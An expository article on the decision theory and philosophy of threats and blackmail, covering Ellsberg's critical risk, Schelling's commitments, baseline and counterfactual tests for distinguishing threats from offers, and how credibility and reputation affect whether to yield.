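# Threats and blackmail resistance: when an agent yields, when it refuses, and what follows

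## What a threat is and how a target can answer it

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone, the target, unless they comply with a demand, where the harm would not otherwise be in the threatener's interest. Examples include a robber demanding the contents of a till, a union announcing a strike that will cost its own members weeks of pay, and a government telling a neighbour to withdraw its troops or face air strikes. The threatener tries to influence what the target does by making refusal lead to a loss.

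The modern study of threats took shape in the 1950s, when American economists and strategists applied game theory to bargaining, crime and nuclear deterrence. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing threats. Decision theorists have since asked whether a rational agent should give in once it believes a threat, or should be the sort of agent that threateners leave alone.

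A target's policy for answering threats determines what happens after a threat is made and, if the threatener can anticipate the policy, also affects whether a threat is made at all. Choosing a policy is difficult because one that does well on one of these may do badly on the other.

### The sequence of moves

A threat unfolds in up to three moves. First, the threatener makes a threat or stays silent. If it makes a threat, the target concedes or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either inflicts the threatened harm or drops the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of what makes threats feasible, uses this order of moves.

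*Extortion and trade negotiations* draws the same tree and adds conditions on the payoffs. The target's concession must be the best outcome for the threatener, or the threat would have no point. Conceding must leave the target worse off than the baseline, which is what would have happened without the threat. Carrying out the threat must leave both parties below that baseline, and the threatener must prefer dropping the threat to carrying it out. Parties often dispute the baseline, which is why threats and hard bargaining can be hard to tell apart.

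Suppose a threatener demands a concession. If the target concedes, the target loses c = 30 and the threatener gains g = 30. If the threatener follows through on the threat, the target loses h = 100 and the threatener loses k = 10. Let q be the probability that the threatener follows through after a refusal. The units can be money or any other measure of how much an outcome matters to each party. The amounts should include effects on later dealings. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a target may lose far more than the sum demanded if conceding invites further threats.

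| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target concedes | −30 | +30 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener drops it | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener follows through | −100 | −10 |

A concession only moves 30 units from one party to the other. Follow-through destroys 110 units and benefits nobody.

Game theorists usually solve such a tree by working backward from the last move. Once the target has refused, the threatener loses 10 by following through and nothing by dropping the threat, so a threatener that considers only future consequences will drop it. A target that knows this refuses, and a threatener that expects a refusal gains nothing by threatening. On these assumptions nobody would make threats and nobody would pay, yet people do both. In practice, the assumption that the target can count on the threat being dropped often fails.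 The threatener may have committed itself to following through, or the target may be unable to tell whether it will.

If the threatener is certain to follow through, its last move is no longer a choice, and each side has one decision left. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* models blackmail this way. If the target gives in, it loses 2 and the blackmailer gains 1; if it refuses, each loses 10. The post classes this as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The advantage goes to whichever side first visibly commits to not backing down, but if both commit, both lose. The comparison captures this race to commit but leaves out the case of a threatener that has been refused and would now rather not carry out its threat.

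### Ellsberg's matrix and the critical risk

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, first given as a public lecture in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) reduced the confrontation to a table in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. He pointed out that carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, which makes the threat hard to believe. Solving the tree from the end reveals the same weakness. The threatener therefore has to make the threat plausible enough to move the victim, for example by irrevocably committing itself to punish or by appearing irrational.

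His example was a New York bank robbery in December 1958, which the mathematician Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. An elderly woman set a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge and passed the teller a note. She claimed that the glass held acid, that she would throw it in his face and that two men with her were ready to shoot. The teller gave her $3,420.

How plausible a threat must be before the target does better to comply depends on what he stands to lose. Casselman assigns illustrative numbers to the teller's losses: 0 if he resists and the robber does not punish him, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she punishes him. If the probability of punishment is q, he loses 100q on average by resisting and 20 for certain by complying. These losses are equal when q = 1/5, so the teller does better to comply if q is higher and to resist if it is lower.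 Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

If the target loses nothing by refusing when the threat is not carried out, the critical risk is c/h. With a concession worth 30 and a threatened loss of 100, it is 0.3. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys all of his $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself. Bob's critical risk is 0.1. Alice's cost and gain matter to Bob only as evidence of how likely she is to press the button, since neither enters into the ratio.

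A low critical risk helps explain why flimsy threats succeed. The economist Tim Harford, in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), observes that the robber stood to gain nothing from throwing acid except a longer prison sentence, so a quick-thinking teller might have refused. But the money was not the teller's, so c was close to zero and even a faint chance of injury was reason enough to comply. The woman was arrested at a second robbery, where her glass turned out to contain tap water.

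The same ratio can work against a powerful threatener. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) asked why American pressure had succeeded against the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but failed against North Vietnam in 1964–65. The Soviet leaders could remove their missiles from Cuba without endangering their regime or their society, while the North Vietnamese leaders had much more at stake than American officials supposed. In Ellsberg's terms, the North Vietnamese leaders' critical risk was far higher and the risk they perceived was far lower, and Washington could do very little about either. Ellsberg took part in both cases and was interpreting them after the event, and he lists several other differences between them, including public support and the military means available. Still, it is clear enough that critical risk rises with the size of the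 demand and falls with the size of the threatened loss.

### Commitment, promise and ultimatum

Three years before Ellsberg's lecture, Schelling (1956) identified the kind of threat that causes the difficulty in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Carrying out such a threat would never serve the threatener's interest, whether before or after the target acts. Examples include threatening to ram a car that fails to give way, or to call a costly strike over a few cents of pay. By contrast, a country that says it will fight if attacked may only be describing incentives it already has.

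A threat that the threatener would have no incentive to carry out needs a commitment, which is an arrangement or disposition that fixes a later action even if that action will then leave the agent worse off. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. A seller who knows the true figure will not believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with an outsider, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who learns of the bet can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

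Schelling also describes a weakness in this device, which is that the seller may offer the outsider a modest sum to cancel the bet. The adversary must therefore be able to see a commitment but not undo it.

A threatener that commits itself to carrying out a threat hopes it won't have to, because it gains only if the target complies. If the target refuses anyway, the commitment is the only remaining reason to carry out the threat. Both sides would then want to undo the commitment, though they may disagree about how.

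A promise is also a commitment, but one made to the other party in the bargain. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a summary of Schelling's later book, explains that a threat makes you worse off if you don't do what I want, while a promise makes you better off if you do. Parties need promises when one must act after the other and could cheat. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly stay silent in return, but neither can find a way to make that silence binding.

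Most threats imply a promise that the threatener won't harm a target that concedes. In the numerical example, this promise is easy to believe because harming a target that has already conceded would leave the threatener 10 worse off for no gain. A promise not to make another demand is much harder to believe.

An ultimatum, in the ordinary diplomatic sense, joins a final demand to a threat, usually with a deadline. Schelling's essay does not define the word, and its nearest term is the final offer, by which a party binds itself to one set of terms and leaves the other side to accept or reject them. A party can deliver an ultimatum without calling it one. According to Ellsberg, when Robert Kennedy delivered the American ultimatum to the Soviet ambassador in October 1962, he denied that it was one, to make it easier to accept. He also indicated privately that American missiles would leave Turkey,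 and denied that this was a trade.

"Blackmail" has different meanings in law and in decision theory. In law, it is typically a demand for money in return for keeping a damaging secret. Lawyers are puzzled that the blackmailer often threatens only what he has a right to do. A photographer may lawfully publish a picture of a temperance campaigner drinking whisky, but he commits a crime if he demands money from the campaigner for not publishing it. Decision theorists follow Ellsberg's broader usage, in which blackmail is any attempt to extract a concession by a threat.

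Each sense covers cases that the other does not. The bank robber was a blackmailer in Ellsberg's sense, though a court would call her crime robbery. A photographer who would profit anyway from selling his picture to a newspaper may be guilty of blackmail in law, but he has made no threat in the decision-theoretic sense, because publication already serves his interest.

### Three kinds of target

A yielding agent concedes whenever the loss from conceding, c, is smaller than the expected harm, q × h. A refusing agent cares about the threatened loss just as much but has a policy of refusing. An indifferent agent doesn't care about the threatened loss, so the threat gives it no reason to concede.

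Suppose the target has received the threat, and there is an even chance (q = 0.5) that the threatener will carry it out. The expected harm from refusing is then 50, compared with a loss of 30 from conceding.

| Agent | Answer | Expected payoff by the agent's own preferences | Expected payoff with the threatened loss counted in full | Threatener's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | Concedes | −30 | −30 | +30 |
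| Refusing | Refuses | −50 | −50 | −5 |
| Indifferent | Refuses | 0 | −50 | −5 |

At this stage the yielding agent does best on any measure that includes the threatened loss. The ranking reverses if the threatener can tell beforehand which agent it faces. The threatener gains 30 by threatening the yielding agent, so it makes the threat and the agent loses 30. It would lose 5 on average by threatening either of the others, so it makes no threat and they lose nothing. Schelling pointed out that a target should show its obstinacy before the threatener has committed itself, because doing so afterwards no longer prevents anything.

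A single refusal is not enough to tell which kind of agent made it. If q were 0.2, the expected harm would be 20, and the yielding agent would also refuse. The two agents behave differently only when q is above the critical risk of 0.3.

The refusing and indifferent agents give the threatener the same answer at every value of q, but they differ in how they protect themselves. When q is 0.5, the refusing agent would pay someone other than the threatener up to 50 for a shield that blocks the harm, while the indifferent agent would pay nothing. If the indifferent agent acts on behalf of people who do mind the loss, they bear the whole expected harm of 50, even though the agent doesn't count it as a loss. Indifference can therefore remove the motive for a threat and still leave people exposed if a threat comes anyway.

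Which answer to a threat is rational depends partly on what a choice is supposed to achieve. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. A CDT agent concedes to a sufficiently credible threat because the threat has already been made and refusing cannot undo that.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. If a threatener chose its targets by predicting how they would respond, an FDT agent treats its choice to refuse as also determining that earlier prediction. It can therefore count the threats that refusal prevents as a benefit of refusing.

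A CDT agent can refuse threats in some cases. If it can easily make a public commitment to refuse before any threat arrives, it has reason to do so, because the commitment may discourage threateners. The two theories differ on what an agent should do when it has made no such commitment and now faces a credible threat.

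## Telling a threat from an offer, a warning or hard bargaining

An agent that refuses threats as a rule must first recognise them. If it treats too many proposals as threats, it loses good trades. For example, a manufacturer that turns away a supplier asking 30 for parts worth 100 gives up 70. An agent that treats too few proposals as threats pays people merely to refrain from harming it, and others learn that it pays. Threateners who know how the agent tells threats from offers can cause this mistake by disguising their demands as offers.

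The wording of a proposal doesn't settle whether it is a threat or an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a conditional threat has the same form as an ordinary offer, since in both one party will do something if and only if the other acts in a certain way. A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug could both say "your money or your life".

A threat and a trade can also have matching payoffs. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares extortion with bargaining over the gains from trade, because in both cases the two parties do better if they agree. The earlier threat came with a demand of 30. A seller might also ask 30 for a machine that is worth 100 to the buyer, and have to pay 10 to scrap it if nobody buys it.

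| Outcome | Target of the threat | Threatener | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | −30 | +30 | +70 | +30 |
| No agreement (the threat is carried out, or the sale fails) | −100 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Gain from agreeing | 70 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Threatener or seller had stayed away | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The gains from agreeing don't distinguish the extortion from the sale, but the results of refusing, shown in the last row, do. The buyer who refuses ends up where he would have been without the seller, while the target who refuses ends up 100 worse off than it would have been without the threatener.

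### The baseline test

Under the baseline test, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than they would normally be (the baseline). A robber who says he will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her purse is making a threat, because she would normally keep her purse and come to no harm. A travel agent selling a package holiday is making an offer, because a customer who refuses to pay wouldn't normally get the holiday anyway. A proposal that combines a reward for compliance with a penalty for refusal counts as a threat.

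Most of the philosophical debate goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two differ in one of his own cases, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave, which is not to beat him at all. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener calls what usually happens the statistical baseline and what ought to happen the moral baseline.

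When the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, Nozick chose whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers the morally required course, in which he is not beaten, so he faces a threat. Nozick applied the same rule to a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands a disagreeable task as well. The addict prefers the usual arrangement to the morally required one, in which the dealer sells him nothing, so this is also a threat.

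Michael Gorr replied that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills seems to be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer instead used a moral baseline, on which a threat is a proposal to leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be. This gives a sensible answer about the electricity company. But an agent must then settle what each party owes the other before it can say whether anyone has threatened it, and parties to a conflict often disagree about that. Critics of moral baselines also point to the police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer may be entitled to say it, but it still looks like coercion.

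Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, tried to do without moral judgements. He adopted the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to using the proposer's past behaviour as the baseline, because a shopkeeper who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a less attractive offer. Zimmerman suggested sometimes comparing the proposal with what the target could do for himself if the proposer had made none. This is close to asking what would have happened if the proposer had stayed away. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, calls Frankfurt's own alternative the "subtraction baseline".

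How much to subtract is still an open question. If we subtract only the slave owner's proposal, he would have beaten the slave as usual, so the proposal looks like an offer. If we also subtract any power he ever had over the slave, there would have been no beatings, so it looks like a threat.

Zimmerman dealt with such cases by holding that an offer can be coercive if the proposer actively prevents the recipient from being in a better position that was feasible. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach and offers him a terrible job as the alternative to starving. The owner of the island's only other factory happens to find him first and offers equally bad terms. Zimmerman argues that both exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him. The distinction also matters for a policy of refusal. If factory owners knew that stranded workers always turned such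 jobs down, they would have no reason to kidnap anyone, but turning down the second owner would leave the man to starve without preventing anything.

### The counterfactual test

The baseline test depends on what happens to the target. Another approach, from the discussion *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and decision theory, depends on why the proposer would do the harm. The opening post defines blackmail in terms of a default in which nobody makes the threat, then questions why that default should affect the choice when it is no longer available once the threat has been made. The post suggests that "don't respond to blackmail" relies mostly on an intuition about which situations count as blackmail.

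One commenter suggested defining the default as what the proposer would do if it did not think of the target as someone who responds to incentives. If the proposer would cause the harm anyway, its proposal to refrain is a trade. If it would not, the harm serves only to influence the target, and the proposal is blackmail.

The commenter applied this to a man who sees a child drowning in a pond and demands $1,000 to pull the child out. His demand is blackmail if he would have rescued the child with no prospect of payment, and a trade, however callous, if he would have walked past. On the stay-away baseline, it is an offer in both cases, because the child would have drowned without him. On a moral baseline that includes a duty to rescue, it is a threat in both cases.

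Another participant objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not well defined. Such an agent might always pay or never pay, and the proposer's best choice would depend on which.

### Four cases

The table shows how both tests apply to a mugger, a supplier who will refuse to sell unless he gets his price, a doctor who warns a patient, and a farmer in a dispute over a shared lane.

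| Case | If the proposer had stayed away | If the target could not respond to incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Mugger | The victim would be unharmed: threat | The mugger would have no use for the threat: threat, in most versions |
| Supplier | The buyer would have no parts from him: offer | He might still sell at the old price: depends on his other customers |
| Doctor | The illness would take its course: no threat | The illness would take its course: no threat |
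| Farmer | Depends on how much of his conduct is subtracted | He would maintain the lane alone: threat |

The counterfactual test can go wrong even for a mugging, which ought to be an easy case. A mugger who found a man unconscious would take his wallet without hurting him. But if the man were awake and certain to hang on to the wallet, shooting him might be the quickest way to get it. The mugger would then harm a victim who could not respond to incentives, so the test would classify "your money or your life" as a trade.

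In the supplier's case, suppose the parts cost him 40 to make and are worth 100 to the manufacturer. He has been charging 60 and now says he will stop selling unless he gets 80. If another customer will pay 80, he would leave regardless of what the manufacturer did, so his proposal counts as a trade under the counterfactual test. If he has no other customer, and the manufacturer would buy at 60 but never at 80, he would do better to keep selling at 60. Walking away is then only a means of pressure, so his proposal counts as blackmail under the test. The manufacturer may be unable to find out whether he has another customer. Most people would call both cases hard bargaining. The two sides disagree about how to divide a surplus of 60 fairly, and a manufacturer that treats the new price as blackmail and refuses to deal at all loses its own share.

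The baseline test handles the supplier better, though its result can depend on the history. If the manufacturer gave up other suppliers because this one promised steady prices, the manufacturer might have been better off if he had never appeared.

A doctor who tells a patient that he will lose his leg without treatment is warning him about a harm she doesn't control. A reputation for refusing can discourage threats, but refusing to listen to the doctor can't make the illness milder, so the patient should find out whether the warning is true. If the doctor is lying to sell an operation, she is deceiving him rather than threatening him. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a bluffed threat is wrong in a different way from a false warning about harm from another source, and is likely to be more wrong.

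Threateners have good reason to pass their threats off as warnings. An example is *National Labor Relations Board v. Four Winds Industries, Inc.* (1976), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Before a vote on whether to unionise, the company told its workers that a union would make unacceptable demands, and that the only possible result was a strike in which strikers would permanently lose their jobs. The court held that this was a "thinly veiled threat" rather than a prediction capable of proof. Several steps in the supposedly inevitable sequence, including rejecting the demands and replacing the strikers, were the company's own decisions.

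*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) gives the example of two farms that share a lane to the public road, one farm lying beyond the other. The far farmer has always maintained the last stretch, which only he uses, and the two have shared the work on the rest. Now he proposes to stop helping with the shared part, expecting the near farmer, who needs it, to maintain it alone. The near farmer replies that if the far farmer stops, nobody will maintain it. Both would be worst off without a usable lane, and the near farmer would rather do all the work than lose it.

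Gauthier considers the near farmer's reply a threat because carrying it out would leave him worse off than giving way. The far farmer's plan is not a threat, since it saves him work and comes with no demand. Gauthier contrasts the reply with a farmer's statement that he won't help with his neighbour's harvest unless the neighbour helps with his. This is not a threat, even though the neighbour would lose by refusing, because the speaker loses nothing by withholding help.

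The counterfactual test gives the same answer as Gauthier about the lane. If the far farmer could not respond to incentives, the near farmer would reluctantly maintain it alone. The baseline test gives different answers depending on the baseline. The far farmer is worse off than if his neighbour had made no threat and kept up the lane, but no worse off than if the neighbour had never lived there, because he would then have had to maintain the whole lane himself. And if he owes a share of the work, he has no claim to a lane that someone else maintains for him.

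An agent in the far farmer's place that refused to give in to "blackmail" would be using its rule to free-ride. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from retaliation, which is harm that one party makes conditional on another's uncooperative act. People tend to accept proportionate retaliation because it sustains cooperation and leaves most of them better off. Neither test reliably separates retaliation from extortion.

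### Threats disguised as offers

A threatener can make a threat look like an offer by first making the victim worse off. Zimmerman discusses a dictator who takes away his subjects' civil rights and then returns them one at a time in exchange for disagreeable tasks. He also imagines someone who removes the life-jacket from a non-swimmer's boat, waits for it to capsize and offers a rescue in return for the man's life savings. Each proposal improves on the victim's situation at the time. The baseline for judging it should therefore be the victim's situation before the proposer first acted.

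That remedy depends on deciding which earlier moves count. Zimmerman is inclined to say that a dealer who quietly buys up all the penicillin and sells it at an outrageous price coerces his customers. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's stock, a dealer charging the same price would only be exploiting them.

A threatener that has changed its own preferences is harder to detect. In the running example, the threatener loses 10 by carrying out the threat. Suppose it comes to enjoy the target's suffering, and this enjoyment is worth 15 to it, so it now gains 5 by doing the harm. It would harm even a target that could not respond to incentives, so its proposal to refrain in return for 30 now counts as a trade under the counterfactual test, and accepting saves the target 70.

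The commenter who proposed the test noticed this problem and suggested applying the test earlier. The threatener would not have acquired the taste without expecting the target to respond to incentives, so the demand is still blackmail. This works if the target knows the threatener's history. An agent that has always enjoyed causing harm passes the test however far back one goes, and its present preferences may be identical to those of an agent that acquired them for profit.

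A policy of refusal gives others less reason to acquire a taste for doing harm, but it doesn't deter someone who would do the harm anyway. Paying a natural sadist saves the target 70 today. But if onlookers can't tell a natural sadist from someone who acquired the taste, they also learn that being cruel is a way to get paid.

Milder versions of the problem are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes Smith, who watches television, and Jones, who disapproves. Smith proposes to stop if Jones pays him. Gorr accepted that this proposal is coercive on his account, even though Smith may just like television and be willing to give it up for money.

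### What an answer encourages

Another contributor to *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* argued that the important difference between blackmail and trade is what agreeing to each encourages. Paying a blackmailer gives others more reason to look for the payer's secrets or kidnap their relatives, while buying from a trader gives others more reason to stock things the buyer wants. An agent would like traders to seek it out and threateners to choose someone else.

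*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds the same difference between trade and extortion when their payoffs match. The difference also shows in how people prepare. People who expect to trade try to make trading easier, while those who expect extortion try to make it harder, for instance by keeping wealth in forms a threatener can't use or by forming alliances against extortionists.

A potential target may also prepare a counterthreat. Suppose Bob, whom Alice threatened in the earlier example, has his own button that destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat then costs her $2,500 instead of $500, and costs Bob $11,000 instead of $10,000. For each dollar she gives up, Bob now loses $4.40 instead of $20. But preparing a counterthreat can look just like preparing a threat.

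Visible commitment is weak evidence of extortion, because ordinary bargainers also commit themselves. In Schelling's example, a house buyer binds himself to a maximum price but threatens the seller with nothing worse than a lost sale.

### A checklist

Each of these questions catches some threats that the others miss, and each has known errors.

1. Does the speaker control the harm? If not, treat the message as a warning and check whether it is true. A speaker may hide its own part in bringing the harm about, as Four Winds did.
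2. Would refusal leave the target worse off than if the proposer had never been involved? If so, suspect a threat. This misses a rescuer who charges for help that he owes. It also catches ordinary sanctions, such as the coach in *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) who makes players run laps if they are late for practice.
3. Would the proposer do the harm to someone who could not respond to incentives? If not, the harm is there for leverage. This wrongly catches some hard bargaining and retaliation, and it misses a threatener that has acquired a taste for the harm.
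4. Is the proposer enforcing something that the target agreed to or owes? If so, treat the proposal as a sanction. Extortionists often claim to be collecting a debt. Having a right to do the threatened act is not enough either: Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial.
5. If the target accepts, would it want others to make similar proposals? If not, accepting may be expensive even when the present terms look good. The answer depends on a guess about who will find out, and a free-rider will always wish for fewer people who enforce the rules.

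A rule of refusal is easiest to justify when the speaker controls the harm, the second and third questions both point to a threat, and the target owes nothing. When the answers conflict, the agent has to weigh the trade it might lose by refusing against the further demands it might invite by yielding.

Sometimes the target can't see what makes an offer coercive. Zimmerman describes two prosecutors who each charge a defendant with trafficking in heroin and then offer to accept a guilty plea to a lesser charge. One believes the trafficking charge will succeed and only later thinks of the bargain. The other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into pleading guilty. Zimmerman judges only the second offer coercive, but both defendants hear the same charge and offer.

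## Judging whether the threat would be carried out

After recognising a threat, a target has to estimate q, the probability that the threatener will carry it out if the target refuses. Conceding has a smaller expected loss than refusing if q is above the critical risk, c/h, which is 0.3 in the running example.

The rule assumes that conceding prevents both the harm and further demands. If there is a probability r that the threatener will do the harm even after the target concedes, the expected loss from conceding is c + r × h, and the target should concede only if q is greater than c/h + r. If r is 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Further demands also raise the threshold. A target that expects to pay 30 twice should count c as 60, which makes the threshold 0.6 if r is 0. A target that expects to pay four times would lose more by conceding than from the threatened harm.

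According to *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the American threat might have failed if the Soviet leaders had thought that President Kennedy could not restrain his officers. The American air force general Curtis LeMay still wanted to attack Cuba after the Soviet Union had agreed to remove its missiles. If the Soviet leaders had expected such an attack whether or not they withdrew, they would have had nothing to gain by withdrawing.

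### Threats without commitment

Working backward from the last move showed that an uncommitted threatener that considers only future consequences will not carry out its threat after a refusal if doing so would leave it worse off. The target should therefore set q at zero and refuse.

Having more time doesn't help the threatener. *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides, describes a game with many rounds. In each round the victim decides how much to pay, and the threatener then either does the harm, which ends the game, or waits. If doing the harm is costly, the threatener always does better by waiting, whatever the victim has paid so far. The victim knows this and never pays, even if the game has no last round.

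Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, also found that a threatener that would lose by doing the harm extracts nothing. Their model assumes that the threatener can do the harm only once and can't bind itself to do it after a refusal or to refrain after a payment.

They also considered someone who would gain by doing the harm. The demand may sound the same to the victim, but it is not a threat in the sense used here. Suppose the aggressor would gain 20 from the harm and the victim would lose 100. If both sides know which round is the last, the aggressor will do the harm in that round whatever it has received, so the victim won't pay then. The aggressor therefore gains nothing by waiting for the last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The victim pays nothing, and the aggressor does the harm at once.

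If there is no fixed last round, the prospect of further payments can keep the aggressor from doing the harm. The slides calculate that if both sides value a payment in the next round at 90% of a payment now, the victim can pay between 2 and 10 per round. Payments of 2 forever are worth 20 today, which equals the aggressor's gain from the harm, and payments of 10 forever are worth 100, which equals the victim's loss from it.

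The payments have to continue because a single large payment usually leaves the aggressor with as much reason to attack as before, as Schwarz and Sonin (2004) point out in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*. They add that payments may make the aggressor stronger and so increase its later demands.

A target has good reason to doubt a threat that would hurt the threatener if carried out. But this result assumes that the target knows how much the threatener would lose, that the harm is a single act, and that the threatener has no contract or later victims to consider. Threateners can try to change each of these conditions.

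### Binding devices and agents

A threatener can become credible by making backing down worse for itself than following through. Suppose it signs a contract to pay an outsider 15 if the target refuses and it fails to do the harm. After a refusal, it would lose 10 by following through and 15 by backing down. A target that learns of the contract seems to have good reason to concede.

But this contract has the same weakness as the house buyer's bet. The outsider gets nothing if the threatener follows through, so he might accept 5 to cancel it. Schelling imagined institutions that would specialise in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating them. He also suggested making bets with many people, because buying out all of them might cost too much.

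Physical arrangements can be harder to cancel. A government may station a small force where it could not escape an attack, which makes a full military response to an attack more likely. Schelling compared such moves to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident. The threatener gives up its chance to prevent the harm and leaves the decision to the target.

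Vague terms also make it easier for the threatener to back down after a refusal, when both sides would like to avoid the harm. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that distributed Marshall Plan aid, announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. It had not settled the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had imposed a penalty. Schelling says this made the plan implausible. A target should therefore ask exactly what would trigger the harm and whether anyone could tell if the threatener had failed to act.

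A threatener can also delegate the decision to someone with different incentives. If it hires an enforcer who earns 5 by doing the harm and loses nothing, the enforcer has reason to act even though the threatener would rather not. In Schelling's example, a car insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it has to protect its reputation for dealing with later accidents.

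Delegating a threat makes it convincing only if the threatener can't easily call the agent off. But an agent whom nobody can call off may also act after the target concedes, as the Soviet leaders might have feared LeMay would. Such delegation raises q, the probability that the threat is carried out if the target refuses, which favours conceding. It also raises r, the probability that the threat is carried out even if the target concedes, which favours refusing.

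### Apparent irrationality

Schelling observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to succeed if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener may be believed because they seem not to understand how much carrying out the threat would hurt them, or seem so vengeful that they don't care. Schelling thought the second approach was probably most available to people who really were vengeful.

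The easier such behaviour is to imitate, the less it should change the target's estimate. Suppose one threatener in ten would follow through out of spite and the rest never would. With no further evidence, q is 0.1 and the target should refuse. Then the threatener flies into a rage. If all spiteful threateners do this and a third of the others can fake it, q rises to 0.25, and the target should still refuse. If only a fifth of the others can fake it, q rises to about 0.36, and the target can expect to lose less by conceding.

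If a target often pays threateners who show rage, more of them will learn to fake it, and rage will become weaker evidence that they would carry out the threat.

In *Threats and Promises*, Eaton and Engers (1994) studied attempts at influence in which the parties don't fully know each other's costs and benefits. Each party may then have an incentive to mislead the other about its own costs and benefits. They found that this incentive can even encourage the behaviour a threat was meant to discourage.

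### Reputation with later victims

A threatener may follow through because other potential victims are watching. In the forum post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines an extortionist with twenty targets. If one refuses, punishing it can persuade the other nineteen to pay. The extortionist might even want one target to refuse, so that it can make an example of that target.

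In the running example, the threatener loses 10 by punishing a refuser and gains 30 from each concession. If nineteen other targets are watching and the punishment raises each one's probability of conceding by two percentage points, the expected gain is 11.4, which exceeds the loss. The threatener may therefore have reason to harm a target that it knows will never concede. A reputation for refusing protects a target much less when others are watching than when the two parties are alone.

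Backward induction can undermine this motive too. If everyone knows that the threatener will face exactly twenty targets in turn, punishing the twentieth would influence no later target. The twentieth can therefore refuse safely, whatever happened to the nineteenth. Punishing the nineteenth would then influence nobody either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Reputation still matters if the threatener may always meet another target, or if the targets suspect that it might carry out threats even when it gains nothing by doing so.

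The other targets also have to find out what happened. Schelling noted that a party can stake its reputation on a demand only if others can observe both the demand and the outcome. One commenter asked Armstrong who the audience would be when a blackmailer releases nude photographs, and the reply was the other people whose photographs the blackmailer holds. But those people must learn that the blackmailer released the photographs because the victim refused to pay. If the victim refuses privately, the blackmailer may gain less from releasing them.

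Armstrong expects punishment to make less sense when many threateners face one target, as when a government deals with many terrorist groups. No other targets are watching, and the government has good reason to discourage the next group by refusing. This argument leaves out that the same threatener may return. Schelling pointed out that two parties who expect to deal with each other again each have a reputation to protect with the other. When there are many threateners and many targets, Armstrong thinks the result is hard to predict and several patterns of behaviour could be stable.

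Armstrong contrasts extortion with "brinksmanship", his term for threatening to wreck a deal unless the other side improves its terms. (Most writers use "brinkmanship" to mean creating a shared risk of disaster.) A reputation for wrecking deals is usually a disadvantage, because potential partners will take their business elsewhere. Victims can't avoid an extortionist so easily.

Several commenters doubted that the distinction was clear. One thought the payoffs looked the same, and asked about Walmart, which had obtained very low prices from suppliers by threatening not to buy from them. Armstrong argued that this was closer to extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible customer would go out of business. In a reply, someone suggested asking whether the threatener would gain by threatening a target it knew would refuse, and then carrying out the threat at a loss to itself.

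The commenter answered that Walmart would lose nothing by turning away an expensive supplier if it could find an adequate cheaper one. In the example given in response, checking a supplier costs $1 and no supplier will accept less than $10. Walmart rejects an offer of $10.50 and publicises the refusal, although replacing that supplier will cost at least $11. It accepts a loss of at least 50 cents to frighten other suppliers.

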